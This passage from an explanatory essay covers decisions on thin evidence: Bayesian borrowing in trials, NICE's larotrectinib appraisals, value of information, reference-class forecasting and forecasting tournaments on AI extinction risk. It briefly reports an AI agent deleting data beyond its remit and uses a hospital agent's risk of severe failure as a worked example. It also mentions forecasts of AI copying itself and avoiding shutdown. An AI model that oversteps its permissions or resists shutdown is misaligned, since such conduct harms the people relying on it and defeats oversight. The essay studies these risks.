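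Because of this trade-off, simulations that compare power with and without borrowing can be misleading. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, recommend first raising the false-positive rate of the test without borrowing to match that of the test with borrowing. In the children's trial, this adjustment removes the advantage of borrowing.

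### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians accept the proof but question the requirement. The false-positive rate describes what would happen if the drug did nothing, whereas a doctor wants to know how likely the drug is to work, given everything observed so far. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) cites the statistician Frank Harrell as a forceful advocate of this view. Tomlinson and colleagues made the same argument when planning the Tigris trial. They conceded that their false-positive rate would exceed 5%, but argued that objecting to this means objecting to the use of a favourable prior.

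Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth largely agree. They think that researchers who want to borrow earlier evidence should give up strict control of false positives, and that the main question is whether that evidence deserves trust.

The children's trial shows why that question matters. Suppose the true response rate is either 20%, which is too low for the drug to be worth using, or 30%. If the adult data justify an 80% probability that the drug works, lowering the bar from 13 to 12 cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 47% to 37%. If the probability is really only 20%, lowering the bar raises that chance slightly, from 15.0% to 15.8%. Borrowing helps when the analogue is good, but the mathematics of the trial cannot establish whether it is.

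A compromise is to decide openly how many extra false positives to accept. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula to link this allowance to the conflict between the old and new data. This makes the trade-off easier to inspect, though somebody still has to choose how many extra false positives the formula should allow.

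The hospital's equivalent of a false positive is approving a dangerous agent. Suppose it approves any agent with an estimated risk below 2% a year. With the vague prior alone, ten years without a failure give an estimate of 4.5%, so no agent could pass. With the mixture prior, an agent passes if it has no failures in ten years, and one with a true failure rate of 10% a year would pass 35% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many submitted agents are likely to be that dangerous.

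### What the FDA asks of a company that borrows

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 allows companies to borrow evidence in a trial's main analysis if they can justify doing so. The agency had already accepted such an analysis in 2022, when it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after a trial that formally incorporated data from an earlier one.

To justify its prior, a company should explain why a trial without borrowing isn't feasible and why the old evidence is relevant. To guard against choosing only favourable studies, it should also list every source it used or left out, including evidence that the drug may not work, and give its reasons. The FDA also warns against borrowing adult results at full weight in a trial of children, because the adult results alone would often meet the criterion for success, whatever happened to the children.

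The company should set its standards for including old studies before it searches for them, and it should fix the criterion for success in advance, along with the prior. A typical criterion is that the posterior probability of a worthwhile benefit exceeds some threshold. If that probability is 98%, there is a 2% chance that the benefit is too small or absent, and the FDA and the company can discuss whether 2% is low enough for the disease.

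The company should also simulate how the design would perform, including in cases where the old evidence is misleading and the drug has no effect in the new patients. The FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company will use on the real data, from the design prior, which generates the simulated patients. If the two were always the same, the simulations would assume that the analogue was right, so the FDA also wants companies to try pessimistic design priors.

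The guidance's position on error rates is close to the Bayesian reply. A company and the FDA can agree not to hold a trial to the usual false-positive rate. They can instead calculate, for example, how often the drug really works among simulated trials that count as successes. The FDA also advises against using the rise in false positives to measure how much a trial borrows. After the trial, the company should report any prior-data conflict and show the results with different amounts of borrowing.

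The guidance is not binding. The FDA published it as a draft for comment. Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) still described it as a draft in June, and no final version had appeared by early December 2026.

### How much borrowing a conclusion needs

In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst repeats the calculation with less and less weight on the analogues until the conclusion changes. Readers can then decide whether they trust the analogues that much, without having to agree on an exact weight. The 72% weight at which the Tigris trial crossed its threshold was a tipping point.

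Sharpe, De and Vanderpuye-Orgle presented an example using synthetic data in *Post-hoc Validation of Robust Mixture Priors for Bayesian Control Arm Augmentation* (May 2026). Their imaginary trial compared newer and older drugs for a rare type of lung cancer in 80 patients, only a quarter of whom took the older drugs. To strengthen this small control group, they borrowed data from an earlier trial of 70 patients, with a planned weight of 0.6. The outcome was the extra time before the cancer progressed.

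| Initial weight on the earlier trial | Estimated benefit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (planned) | 7.6 months | 2.9 to 12.7 |
| 0.1 (tipping point) | 6.8 months | −0.1 to 12.7 |
| 0 (no borrowing) | 5.0 months | −4.0 to 12.7 |

At a weight of 0.1, the interval just includes zero, so the trial no longer demonstrates a benefit. A reader who thinks there is even a modest chance that the earlier trial is relevant can accept the conclusion.

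Sharpe and colleagues also propose a test of whether the planned weight was right. They found that the data were 4.9 times as probable under the model with a weight of 0.6 as under the model with a weight of 0.1. This is weaker support for 0.6 than it seems, because the probability of the data under a mixture prior is a weighted average of their probabilities under its two components. If the data are more probable under the component based on the earlier trial than under the vague one, the highest possible weight will always get the best result. The ratio between 0.6 and 0.1 also can never exceed 6. A ratio of 4.9 is good evidence that the old controls were a better guide to the data than the vague component, but not that 0.6 was the right weight.

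The hospital can calculate the smallest initial weight on the analogues that would put the agent's risk below 2% under the mixture prior. That weight is 36% after ten years without a failure and 94% after one failure. The engineer and the safety officer might easily agree that the analogues deserve a weight between those two figures.

But a tipping point accounts only for the possibilities included in the model. Suppose the safety officer gives the hidden backup flaw a 5% probability and thinks an agent with the flaw has a 50% chance of causing a severe failure next year. Then even if the analogues get all the remaining weight, the estimated risk after ten clean years is 3.8%, and no amount of borrowing can bring it below 2%.

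## How rare-disease assessors decide on thin evidence

After a regulator such as the FDA approves a drug, a health system has to decide whether to pay for it. For a rare disease, both decisions may be based on data from the same few dozen patients.

### From submission to decision

In England, NICE begins with the drug manufacturer's submission of clinical evidence and an economic model. An external assessment group, often a university team, critiques both and may build models of its own. A committee then questions the company, the assessors, doctors and patients, and issues draft guidance for public comment. It meets again to consider the comments, and the parties can appeal before the guidance becomes final. If NICE recommends the drug, the health service has to provide it.

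The economic model turns clinical results into costs and QALYs. For the cancer drug larotrectinib, the manufacturer Bayer divided patients' lives into the time before the cancer progresses, the time after it progresses, and death. Survival curves gave the share of patients in each state in every week for 80 years. Bayer multiplied the time in each state by a weight for quality of life to get QALYs, and did the same for standard care. The committee's main figure is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER:

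ICER = (cost with the drug − cost with standard care) / (QALYs with the drug − QALYs with standard care)

NICE's usual threshold has long been £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and NICE is more cautious above £20,000 if the cost-effectiveness ratio is uncertain. In December 2025 the government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000.

A separate programme for highly specialised technologies has a much higher threshold. It takes treatments for severe diseases that affect no more than about 1 in 50,000 people in England, and only if at most a few hundred patients would be eligible. *Uncertainties in evaluating the health-related quality of life and disease burden* (Looby, Dymond and colleagues, 2024) gives the threshold as £100,000 per QALY, rising to as much as £300,000 for treatments that add more than 10 QALYs per patient.

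A review covered the 24 appraisals in NICE's rare-disease programme that had reached at least one committee meeting by February 2022. NICE had finished 17 of them and approved all 17 treatments in some form. It recommended ten outright, though one of these was for only some of the licensed patients. It approved six for a limited period while the company collected more data. For the last one, it made different decisions for two groups of patients. The committees may still have doubted the evidence, since they took up to five meetings to reach a decision. The seven unfinished appraisals may also have included the more doubtful treatments.

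### One mutation in seventeen cancers

Larotrectinib went through NICE's ordinary programme. It treats tumours in which an NTRK gene has fused with another gene, producing a protein that keeps sending growth signals. The drug blocks the protein wherever in the body the tumour started. Fewer than 1% of lung, colorectal and breast cancers have such a fusion, but more than 90% of some very rare cancers do.

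The first main analysis of larotrectinib, a drug for tumours with a TRK gene fusion, covered 55 patients with 17 types of cancer, or about three patients per type. *Rationale and design of ON-TRK* (Yang, Brose and colleagues, 2022) reports that tumours shrank substantially in 75% of them. The patients came from three early trials without control groups. On this evidence, the FDA approved the drug for adults and children with any solid tumour that has the fusion, and the European regulator later did the same.

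By NICE's first appraisal, Bayer had results for 102 patients and a response rate of 72%. It lumped all tumour types together by applying this rate to each of them. NICE's *Committee discussion*, the record of that appraisal, gives several reasons why the committee rejected this assumption. Tumours with NTRK3 fusions had a response rate of 82%, while those with NTRK2 fusions had a low one. Tumours that began in the brain or spinal cord responded much less than others, possibly because the drug does not easily enter the brain. The committee also knew about the failure of BRAF drugs in colorectal cancer.

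Separate estimates for each tumour type would have been useless because some types had only one patient. The one patient with pancreatic cancer did not respond, giving a response rate of 0%, and the one with a rare kidney tumour did, giving a rate of 100%. NICE's assessors therefore used a hierarchical model and estimated an overall response rate of 57%.

The drop from 72% came largely from weighting the average differently. The company averaged over patients, so the tumour types most common in the trials dominated its figure, and these also tended to have high response rates. A hierarchical model gives small groups more influence on the average. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients have one of three tumour types, each with a response rate of 85%, and the other 40 have one of ten types, each with a rate of 50%. The response rate is then 71% averaged over patients but 58% averaged over tumour types.

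Recruitment in the largest trial could have made this problem worse. When a tumour type showed a response, the investigators enrolled more patients with that type. Tumour types that responded, whether because of biology or early luck, therefore contributed more patients to the average.

The NHS needs the response rate for the mix of tumours its own doctors will treat, and neither average necessarily gives that. The mix includes types that no trial patient had, for which the committee would have had to assume a response. It preferred the 57%, with its wide range of uncertainty, because that figure at least allowed for differences between tumours.

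In June 2019 the head of NHS England promised to fast-track drugs of this kind, but NICE rejected this one in its first draft decision in January 2020 (Cancer Research UK, *New breed of targeted cancer drug gets initial no for NHS*, 2020). An NHS director blamed Bayer's price. Later that year NICE recommended the drug for the Cancer Drugs Fund, which pays for promising cancer drugs while the health service collects more data about them. This is called managed access, in which a drug is approved temporarily and then reviewed.

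### Stand-ins for a missing control group

A response rate measures how often tumours shrink, but calculating the ICER requires an estimate of how much longer and better patients live than they would have without the drug. For the review at the end of managed access, Bayer had results from 364 trial patients but still no control group. It built one, known as an external control arm, from old medical records, as researchers had done for cetuximab.

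For adults, Bayer used VICTORIA, a study of 2013 to 2023 records from people with similar tumours who had received other treatments. For patients aged 21 or under, it used French and German records of children and young people treated with chemotherapy between 2000 and 2022. Bayer then weighted the larotrectinib patients so that, as a group, they matched the comparison patients on known predictors of survival.

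NICE's *Larotrectinib for treating NTRK fusion-positive solid tumours* (2026), the draft guidance from this review, reports the results as hazard ratios, where 0.5 means patients on the drug die at half the rate of the others at any given time. The ratio for adults was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.83. For younger patients it was 0.21, but the interval ran from 0.02 to 2.84, so the data were compatible with anything from a very large benefit to serious harm.

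The committee judged both comparisons unsuitable for its decision:

- The adult records covered only five tumour types, and the younger patients' records covered only infantile fibrosarcoma, which responds well to the drug. Neither could represent the full range of tumours.
- People in VICTORIA had not entered a trial of an NTRK drug, because they were ineligible or chose not to. They may have differed from the trial patients in ways that nobody recorded.
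- VICTORIA stopped following patients when they switched to an NTRK drug. Patients may have switched because their cancer was getting worse.

These faults don't all favour the drug. If the sickest patients left the comparison group early, standard care would look better than it was. Too many responsive tumours in the comparison would push the estimate the other way. The committee could not correct the result because it did not know the size of either bias, and a narrower interval would not have helped. Wiedmann, Nolte and Cairns (2025), in *Evidence quality and uncertainties considered in appraisal documents of drugs*, report that German assessors are also strict about such evidence and usually reject indirect comparisons that do not adjust for differences between patients.

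Bayer also tried using patients as their own controls, comparing how long larotrectinib held back each patient's cancer with how long their previous treatment had. This comparison tends to favour the new drug because many patients received it only after their previous treatment had failed.

### Surrogates and borrowed quality of life

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. Tumour response was the surrogate for survival in the larotrectinib trials, because only 14 of the 102 patients in the 2020 appraisal had died. The committee accepted that tumours shrank but was unsure how much longer the patients would live.

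For the 2026 review, NICE's assessors built a model that made the link explicit. If *r* is the response rate, *S*_R(*t*) the share of responders alive at time *t* and *S*_N(*t*) the share of non-responders alive, then survival with the drug is

*S*(*t*) = *r S*_R(*t*) + (1 − *r*) *S*_N(*t*).

They used *S*_N(*t*) for standard care. This assumes that no tumour would shrink without larotrectinib and that responders would otherwise have lived no longer than non-responders. The survival gain is then *r*(*S*_R(*t*) − *S*_N(*t*)), which is proportional to the response rate *r*. The two estimates of that rate from 2020 were 72% and 57%, and using the lower one instead of the higher would cut the gain by about a fifth.

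The model exaggerates the gain if standard care shrinks some tumours, or if responders tend to have slower-growing cancers anyway. Doctors also told the committee that survival among responders may vary widely by tumour type. The committee still thought this model was probably the best available, partly because the assessors could adjust it to the mix of tumours in NHS patients. Critics at Bayer objected that the model borrowed results across tumour types on untestable assumptions, but the committee replied that giving every type the same response rate may be at least as strong an assumption.

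Quality-of-life weights often come from analogues too. NICE's preferred questionnaire includes a question about walking, for example, so it can miss the benefit of a treatment that lets a disabled child crawl. Looby and colleagues found that ten of the 24 highly specialised submissions used vignettes, written descriptions of life with the disease that people rate. In five of these, assessors or committees objected that health professionals had rated them instead of the patients' carers. Five submissions took quality-of-life data from trials without a control group, and the assessors of one called its data "at best uncertain".

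In ten submissions, companies estimated the burden on carers using data from a different disease, and only one of these companies asked experts whether the match was plausible. That company was seeking approval for a treatment for alpha-mannosidosis, a rare inherited disorder, and used figures for people who care for relatives with multiple sclerosis. British specialists matched the stages of the two diseases. Committees often criticized the other companies for offering little evidence that the diseases they compared affect carers in the same way.

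Expert opinion fills many of these gaps, but it can also be thin. In 2020 the clinical experts could not say whether the response to larotrectinib should differ between tumour types. By 2026 the experts expected it to. In Turner and colleagues' method, assessors give a range for each bias, which would at least have recorded how unsure the earlier experts were.

### The review after managed access

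The NHS collected data on larotrectinib from April 2020 to December 2024, covering 60 patients with tumours at 14 sites in the body. The response rate was 72%, compared with 65% among 304 patients in the main trial analysis. The margin of error for a group of 60 is about 11 percentage points either way, so the two rates are compatible. Half the NHS patients were expected to live at least 45 months. This was a less favourable result than in the trials, where more patients had received further treatment after their cancer progressed.

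In March 2026 the committee provisionally recommended that the NHS should not use the drug routinely, though people already taking it could continue. The committee said it could not determine the most likely cost per QALY, and asked Bayer for results by tumour type and age. NICE's provisional timetable set a second meeting for 9 September and publication for 18 November.

In 2020, NICE had data on 102 patients and was deciding whether to pay for the drug while it learned more. It agreed to. By 2026 it had data on more than 400 patients, but it was deciding whether to pay indefinitely, and it proposed to stop. The added data had narrowed the 95% interval for the average response rate from about 24 percentage points in the first analysis to 11 in the latest. But the committee's main doubts concerned differences between tumours and survival without the drug, and data on more treated patients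 did little to settle the second.

### What more evidence is worth

Value-of-information analysis estimates whether new data would be worth collecting. Suppose a drug costs £60,000 more per patient than standard care. At £30,000 per QALY, that money could buy 2 QALYs for other patients. The drug is equally likely to add 4 QALYs per patient or 1. Its net benefit is therefore either +2 or −1 QALYs per patient, with an average of +0.5, so on present evidence the health system should fund it.

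Somebody who knew the truth would fund the drug only if it were excellent, for an average net benefit of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The expected value of perfect information is the difference between this average and the best that anyone can do today:

EVPI = E[max *B*(*d*, θ)] − max E[*B*(*d*, θ)]

Here *B* is the net benefit of decision *d* when the truth is θ, and each maximum is over the possible decisions. In the example, the formula gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 QALYs per patient. If 200 future patients depend on the decision, that is 100 QALYs, worth £3 million at the same threshold. No study that costs more than this can be worthwhile.

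Real studies are worth less because they can be wrong. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, a good result raises the expected net benefit to 1.4 QALYs per patient and a bad one lowers it to −0.4, so the health system would fund the drug only after a good result. The expected net benefit would then average 0.7, which is 0.2 more than without the study, so the study is worth 0.2 QALYs per patient. If the study is right only 60% of the time, the expected net benefit is still 0.2 after a bad result. The health system would fund the drug either way, so the study is worth nothing.

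Managed access is attractive when a drug looks worthwhile on average but might not be. In the example, refusing the drug until better data arrive would deprive each patient of 0.5 QALYs, and funding it permanently would remove the option to stop. A temporary approval avoids both losses, provided the health system can stop funding the drug and the new data could change the decision.

Larotrectinib's period in the fund met the second condition only in part. Every patient in the NHS records had taken the drug, so the records could not show what would have happened without it. Managed access can make this harder to learn, because once a drug is available, fewer suitable patients remain on standard care. Roche, which makes a similar drug called entrectinib, told NICE that the health service had identified too few eligible patients, and did not make a full submission at the end of that drug's period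 in the fund. NICE therefore could not make a recommendation, as its *Entrectinib for treating NTRK fusion-positive solid tumours* records.

Regulators also require companies to keep collecting safety data after approval. Yang and colleagues planned to monitor up to 300 larotrectinib patients because, by the rule of three, that number gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1% of patients.

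### Does rarity deserve special treatment?

"Flexibility" for rare diseases can mean inferring more from little data, accepting more uncertainty, or placing a higher value on treating people with rare conditions. A committee can do any of these without the others.

Assessors with thin evidence can use statistics to infer more from it, or they can accept more uncertainty. A hierarchical model improves the estimates if its assumptions hold, however common the disease is. Accepting more uncertainty leaves the estimates unchanged but lets assessors recommend a treatment despite a greater chance of being wrong. NICE's committees must consider doing this where evidence is hard to gather, as it is for rare diseases and for children.

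Placing a higher value on treating a condition raises the amount the health system will pay for the same gain in health. In the larotrectinib review, Bayer wanted to multiply the QALYs gained by about 1.6 because of the severity of the patients' cancers, and the committee accepted 1.2. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, these weights are equivalent to paying about £32,000 and £24,000. But the weight is for severity, so an equally severe common disease would receive it too. The higher threshold for highly specialised technologies is much closer to a premium for rarity.

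Countries often combine these policies. *Should rare and ultrarare diseases be treated differently in health coverage decisions?* (Probst, Rola and colleagues, 2026) drew on 17 earlier reviews and official documents from 11 countries. Of the 47 countries it identified, 29 used extra criteria for rare diseases, most often the severity of the disease and the drug's advantage over existing treatments. Only Canada and the United Kingdom used a broad set. Probst and colleagues point out that the lists of criteria mix value judgements, payment arrangements and rules about evidence.

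Supporters of special treatment argue that evidence for rare diseases will always be weak. A company cannot recruit a thousand patients if only a hundred exist, so an ordinary standard of proof would leave these patients without treatment however good the drug was. They also appeal to solidarity, to priority for the worst off, and to the "rule of rescue", the feeling that a society should try to save an identifiable person in danger. Some add that companies would not develop drugs for so few customers without higher prices.

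Critics reply that the money comes from other patients' care. At £100,000 per QALY, £1 million buys 10 QALYs, and at £20,000 it buys 50. Critics see no reason why someone with a rare disease should have a stronger claim than someone equally ill with a common one. The incentives argument is also open to doubt, because companies do not have to disclose their development costs, and some studies describe drugs for rare diseases as lucrative.

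The supporters' strongest argument is about evidence, but it justifies a lower standard of proof, not a higher price. Severity and lack of alternatives may justify a higher price, but they are not the same as rarity. Germany's system shows how easily the standard of proof and the price can become linked. According to Wiedmann and colleagues, it generally presumes that a new drug for a rare disease has an added benefit, without requiring a comparison with existing treatment, until annual revenue exceeds €30 million. The data may not support that presumption, but the benefit rating is then used in price negotiations.

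### What a new AI agent lacks

The hospital group with the new AI agent also has to decide on thin evidence, but its position is worse than NICE's in four ways. One is that NICE had direct evidence of the outcome in question. Even among the first 55 patients, about 41 had tumours that responded, while the hospital group has only ten system-years of experience with its agent and has seen no severe failures.

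NICE could also draw on biologists' understanding of how NTRK fusions drive some tumours and how the drug blocks them. This helped to identify cases where the analogy might fail, such as NTRK2 fusions and brain tumours. After some deletions had happened, OpenAI traced them to a directory setting, but nobody can say as specifically which jobs will lead an agent to overstep.

A disease also changes slowly. Records of infantile fibrosarcoma from 2000 still describe the same disease, even though its treatment has changed. But a company may replace an AI model within months, so if the hospital collected data for as long as the NHS did on larotrectinib, most of the data would describe agents no longer in use.

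NICE can reverse a decision to fund a drug. If larotrectinib is poor value, the loss builds up patient by patient until the NHS stops offering it. The hospital can withdraw an agent after its first severe failure, but that failure may already have killed people, and copies with the same flaw may fail at the same time.

The hospital could still borrow the idea of managed access by starting at one site, letting the agent delete data only with approval, and setting a date and criteria for deciding whether to continue. This would limit the damage but provide little direct evidence about severe failures. By the rule of three, ruling out an annual risk above 2% takes about 150 failure-free system-years, or 30 copies running for five years. To learn anything sooner, the hospital would have to record smaller, more frequent events, such as attempted deletions that a person blocked, and estimate how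 often they would have led to severe harm.

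## Reference-class forecasting and its record

Kahneman and Tversky proposed reference-class forecasting as a remedy for planners' optimism, and the British government has used it since 2004 to correct the budgets of transport projects. Forecasters known for using base rates (the frequencies of past events) have also estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

### The textbook that took eight years

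In the 1970s, Kahneman and a group of colleagues in Israel were writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making. He asked each of them to write down how long it would take to hand the finished book to the Ministry of Education. Every answer was between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert on curriculums, how long similar groups had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, that the others had taken seven to ten years, and that this group was slightly below average.

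The group carried on anyway. It finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result (Flyvbjerg, 2006, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*). In a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman said the right answer had been evident at the time but "idiotically, I didn't act on it".

The expert's written answer came from the inside view, which predicts from the details of the plan, while the spoken answer came from the outside view, which predicts from the record of similar cases. A planner who takes the inside view adds up the steps that have to happen and tends to leave out the many problems that are each unlikely, even though a few of them usually occur.

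Flyvbjerg sets out the method in three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, then finds the distribution of their outcomes, and finally places the new project in that distribution. Kahneman and Tversky's version of the last step allows for the project's own features. The forecaster studies the distribution, guesses where the new case will fall, and then moves the guess towards the class average:

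forecast = *m* + ρ(*g* − *m*)

Here *m* is the class average, *g* is the guess, and ρ is the correlation between such guesses and the outcomes. Suppose the textbook group had seen the record and guessed seven years because its members worked well together. If finished projects averaged 8.5 years and ρ is 0.2, the forecast is 8.5 + 0.2 × (7 − 8.5), or 8.2 years. As in partial pooling, the forecast falls between the class average and the guess, with ρ as the weight on the case's own evidence.

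Kahneman advised using more than one reference class. If the classes give similar estimates, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think harder.

### The Edinburgh tram

In 2004 the UK Department for Transport published "uplifts", percentages that planners should add to their cost estimates. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had calculated them from the overruns of finished projects.

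| Type of project | Projects in the class | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |

The 57% figure for rail means that four in five of the past rail projects overran by 57% or less. A government that funds many projects can use the 50% column, because savings on some will help pay for overruns on others, but a city building a single line with no spare money needs the 80% column.

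The first recorded use of reference-class forecasting was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, making about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup, which reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts instead. This raised the estimate to £357 million (£255 million × 1.40) for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million (£255 million × 1.57) for an 80% chance. Arup thought even these figures were low, because the uplifts were meant for projects about to be approved and this one was at an earlier stage.

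The promoters didn't adopt Arup's approach when they planned the wider tram network. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes how the promoters lowered the correction instead. In 2005 they argued that the tram was a "standard" civil engineering project, which reduced the starting uplift from 66% to 44%. The standard class in the study they relied on contained only three projects, all roads. They then cut the uplift to 24% because they were making progress in managing 237 identified risks. By the final business case in 2007, they had dropped the separate uplift for optimism and kept only a risk allowance of 15%, which had a 90% chance of being enough according to their own simulation. The official figure for the same chance on a rail project was 68%.

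The tram overran by 52% in real terms, between the official rail figures of 40% and 57%. Adding 57% to the 2007 base estimate of £449 million would have given about £705 million, compared with the project's funding of £545 million. One project is weak evidence for a method, and Flyvbjerg was assessing guidance he had helped to write. But the case shows how adjusting for a project's specifics can undo the whole correction. The promoters had a reason for each reduction, and nobody could test those reasons until construction began. Flyvbjerg and Budzier therefore want planners to lower an uplift only on objective evidence.

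The method also does little about deliberate underestimates. Flyvbjerg points out that cities compete for national funds, so a city that submits an honest forecast may lose to one that doesn't. He recommends independent review and penalties for misleading forecasts.

### How stable the classes are

*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, expanded the reference class for rail from 46 projects in 2004 to 355. The median overrun fell from 40% to 19%, while the 80th percentile rose only slightly, from 57% to 60%. If the larger class is the better guide, the smaller one greatly overstated the typical overrun but was about right on large overruns.

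The estimate also depends on which statistic planners use. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) bases its uplifts on the mean, after trimming the most extreme projects. For rail, the uplift is 56% at the earliest stage of planning and 30% at the last, while the median is 19% at both. The mean is higher at the earliest stage because more of those projects go on to very large overruns. The 80th percentile at that stage is 121%.

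Only 18 of the 355 rail projects were British. The consultancy pooled them with the rest because it found no statistically significant difference in overruns, but a sample of 18 would reveal only a large difference. The case for pooling the passenger figures was weaker. The median British project had 4% fewer passengers than forecast, compared with 30% fewer in the pooled class. This difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), and the consultancy recommended using the pooled figure until more data arrived. Rare-disease researchers would call this lumping. A hierarchical model would have adjusted the pooled figure towards the result for the 14 British projects with passenger data.

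### Does the method improve forecasts?

The 2020 update also reviews studies of the method's accuracy. Oxford Global Projects holds Flyvbjerg's database and has an interest in the method's success, but some of the studies cited in the update are good tests. Bayram and Al-Jibouri built a reference class from three quarters of 420 Turkish building projects and used it to forecast the final costs of the rest. The forecasts were more accurate than the contract prices. The method was also the most accurate of several when the starting estimates came from early in the design, but regression and a kind of neural network were more accurate with later estimates.

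Batselier and Vanhoucke compared forecasting methods on 56 construction projects. Reference-class forecasting was more accurate than computer simulation of a project's risks or extrapolation from the project's progress so far. They tried four classes, from a whole sector of the industry down to projects by the same company, and the narrowest gave the best cost forecasts. They concluded that the method outperforms the others only if the class is large enough and similar enough to the project.

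Other studies in the review are weaker evidence. Two papers on British offshore wind farms, with nine and ten projects, found that using reference classes makes a project more likely to stay within budget. But they recommended larger budgets, which are easier to stay within however they are calculated. At an Australian water company, 11 projects planned with a related method finished 3.5% below their contract budgets on average, while 30 conventional projects finished 5.2% above. The projects were not randomly assigned to the two methods, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

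Several results favour combining the outside view with details of the project, as we would expect from partial pooling. For a bridge and for a set of eight car plants, Bayesian forecasts that used both were more accurate than forecasts that used only one. In Saudi Arabia, a model that predicted overruns from their causes in earlier projects did better than a plain reference class.

All these tests used finished projects with measured costs. Oxford Global Projects considers a class of fewer than 20 too small. The hospital group has four candidate analogues for its agent, and none has a clear count of severe failures. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes without precedent. Flyvbjerg adds that choosing a class is harder for a new and unfamiliar technology.

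### Conflicts and forecasting tournaments

Green and Armstrong's experiment with structured analogies was closer to the hospital's problem, because their experts had only a few past cases to work with. For the eight conflicts, unaided experts picked the right outcome from a list 32% of the time, little better than chance. Experts who used the structured procedure were right 46% of the time. Those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time.

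The rise from 32% to 46% supports using analogies systematically. The 60% figure is harder to interpret, because people with direct experience of a similar dispute may also understand the new one better. The procedure usually relied on the outcome of a single best match, so it did not test whether how often an outcome occurs in a whole class is a good guide to its probability.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues had many more forecasts to study. Their Good Judgment Project competed in tournaments, funded by the US intelligence community, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) found that a training module in probabilistic reasoning, which took less than an hour, improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* reports that,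 of the principles taught, the use of comparison classes and base rates contributed most.

The project assigned people to the training at random, so the training probably caused the improvement. But the training taught several skills at once, and forecasters chose when to use a comparison class. Those who often used one may also have been more careful in other ways.

Tetlock's team called the most accurate participants "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), later research found that they stayed accurate over several years, which luck would not explain. This is evidence of general forecasting skill, and choosing good reference classes is only one part of that skill. Their record also comes from questions that resolved within about two years, many of them on subjects with a long history of similar events.

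### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity up to 2100. It rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%.

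Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as high. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of debate and payments for persuading others.

Neither figure reliably represents the views of its whole profession. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out. Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities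 or had already thought about the subject.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. It recruited 11 people who thought AI unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

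The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that misunderstanding probably did not cause the remaining disagreement, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little either. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair. Progress in many other AI abilities mattered less.

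The groups even agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human ability in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

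The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years.

Part of the disagreement was about reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Both are outside views supported by a historical record. The sceptics' class contains far more cases, but the concerned group would say that few involved anything smarter than people. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

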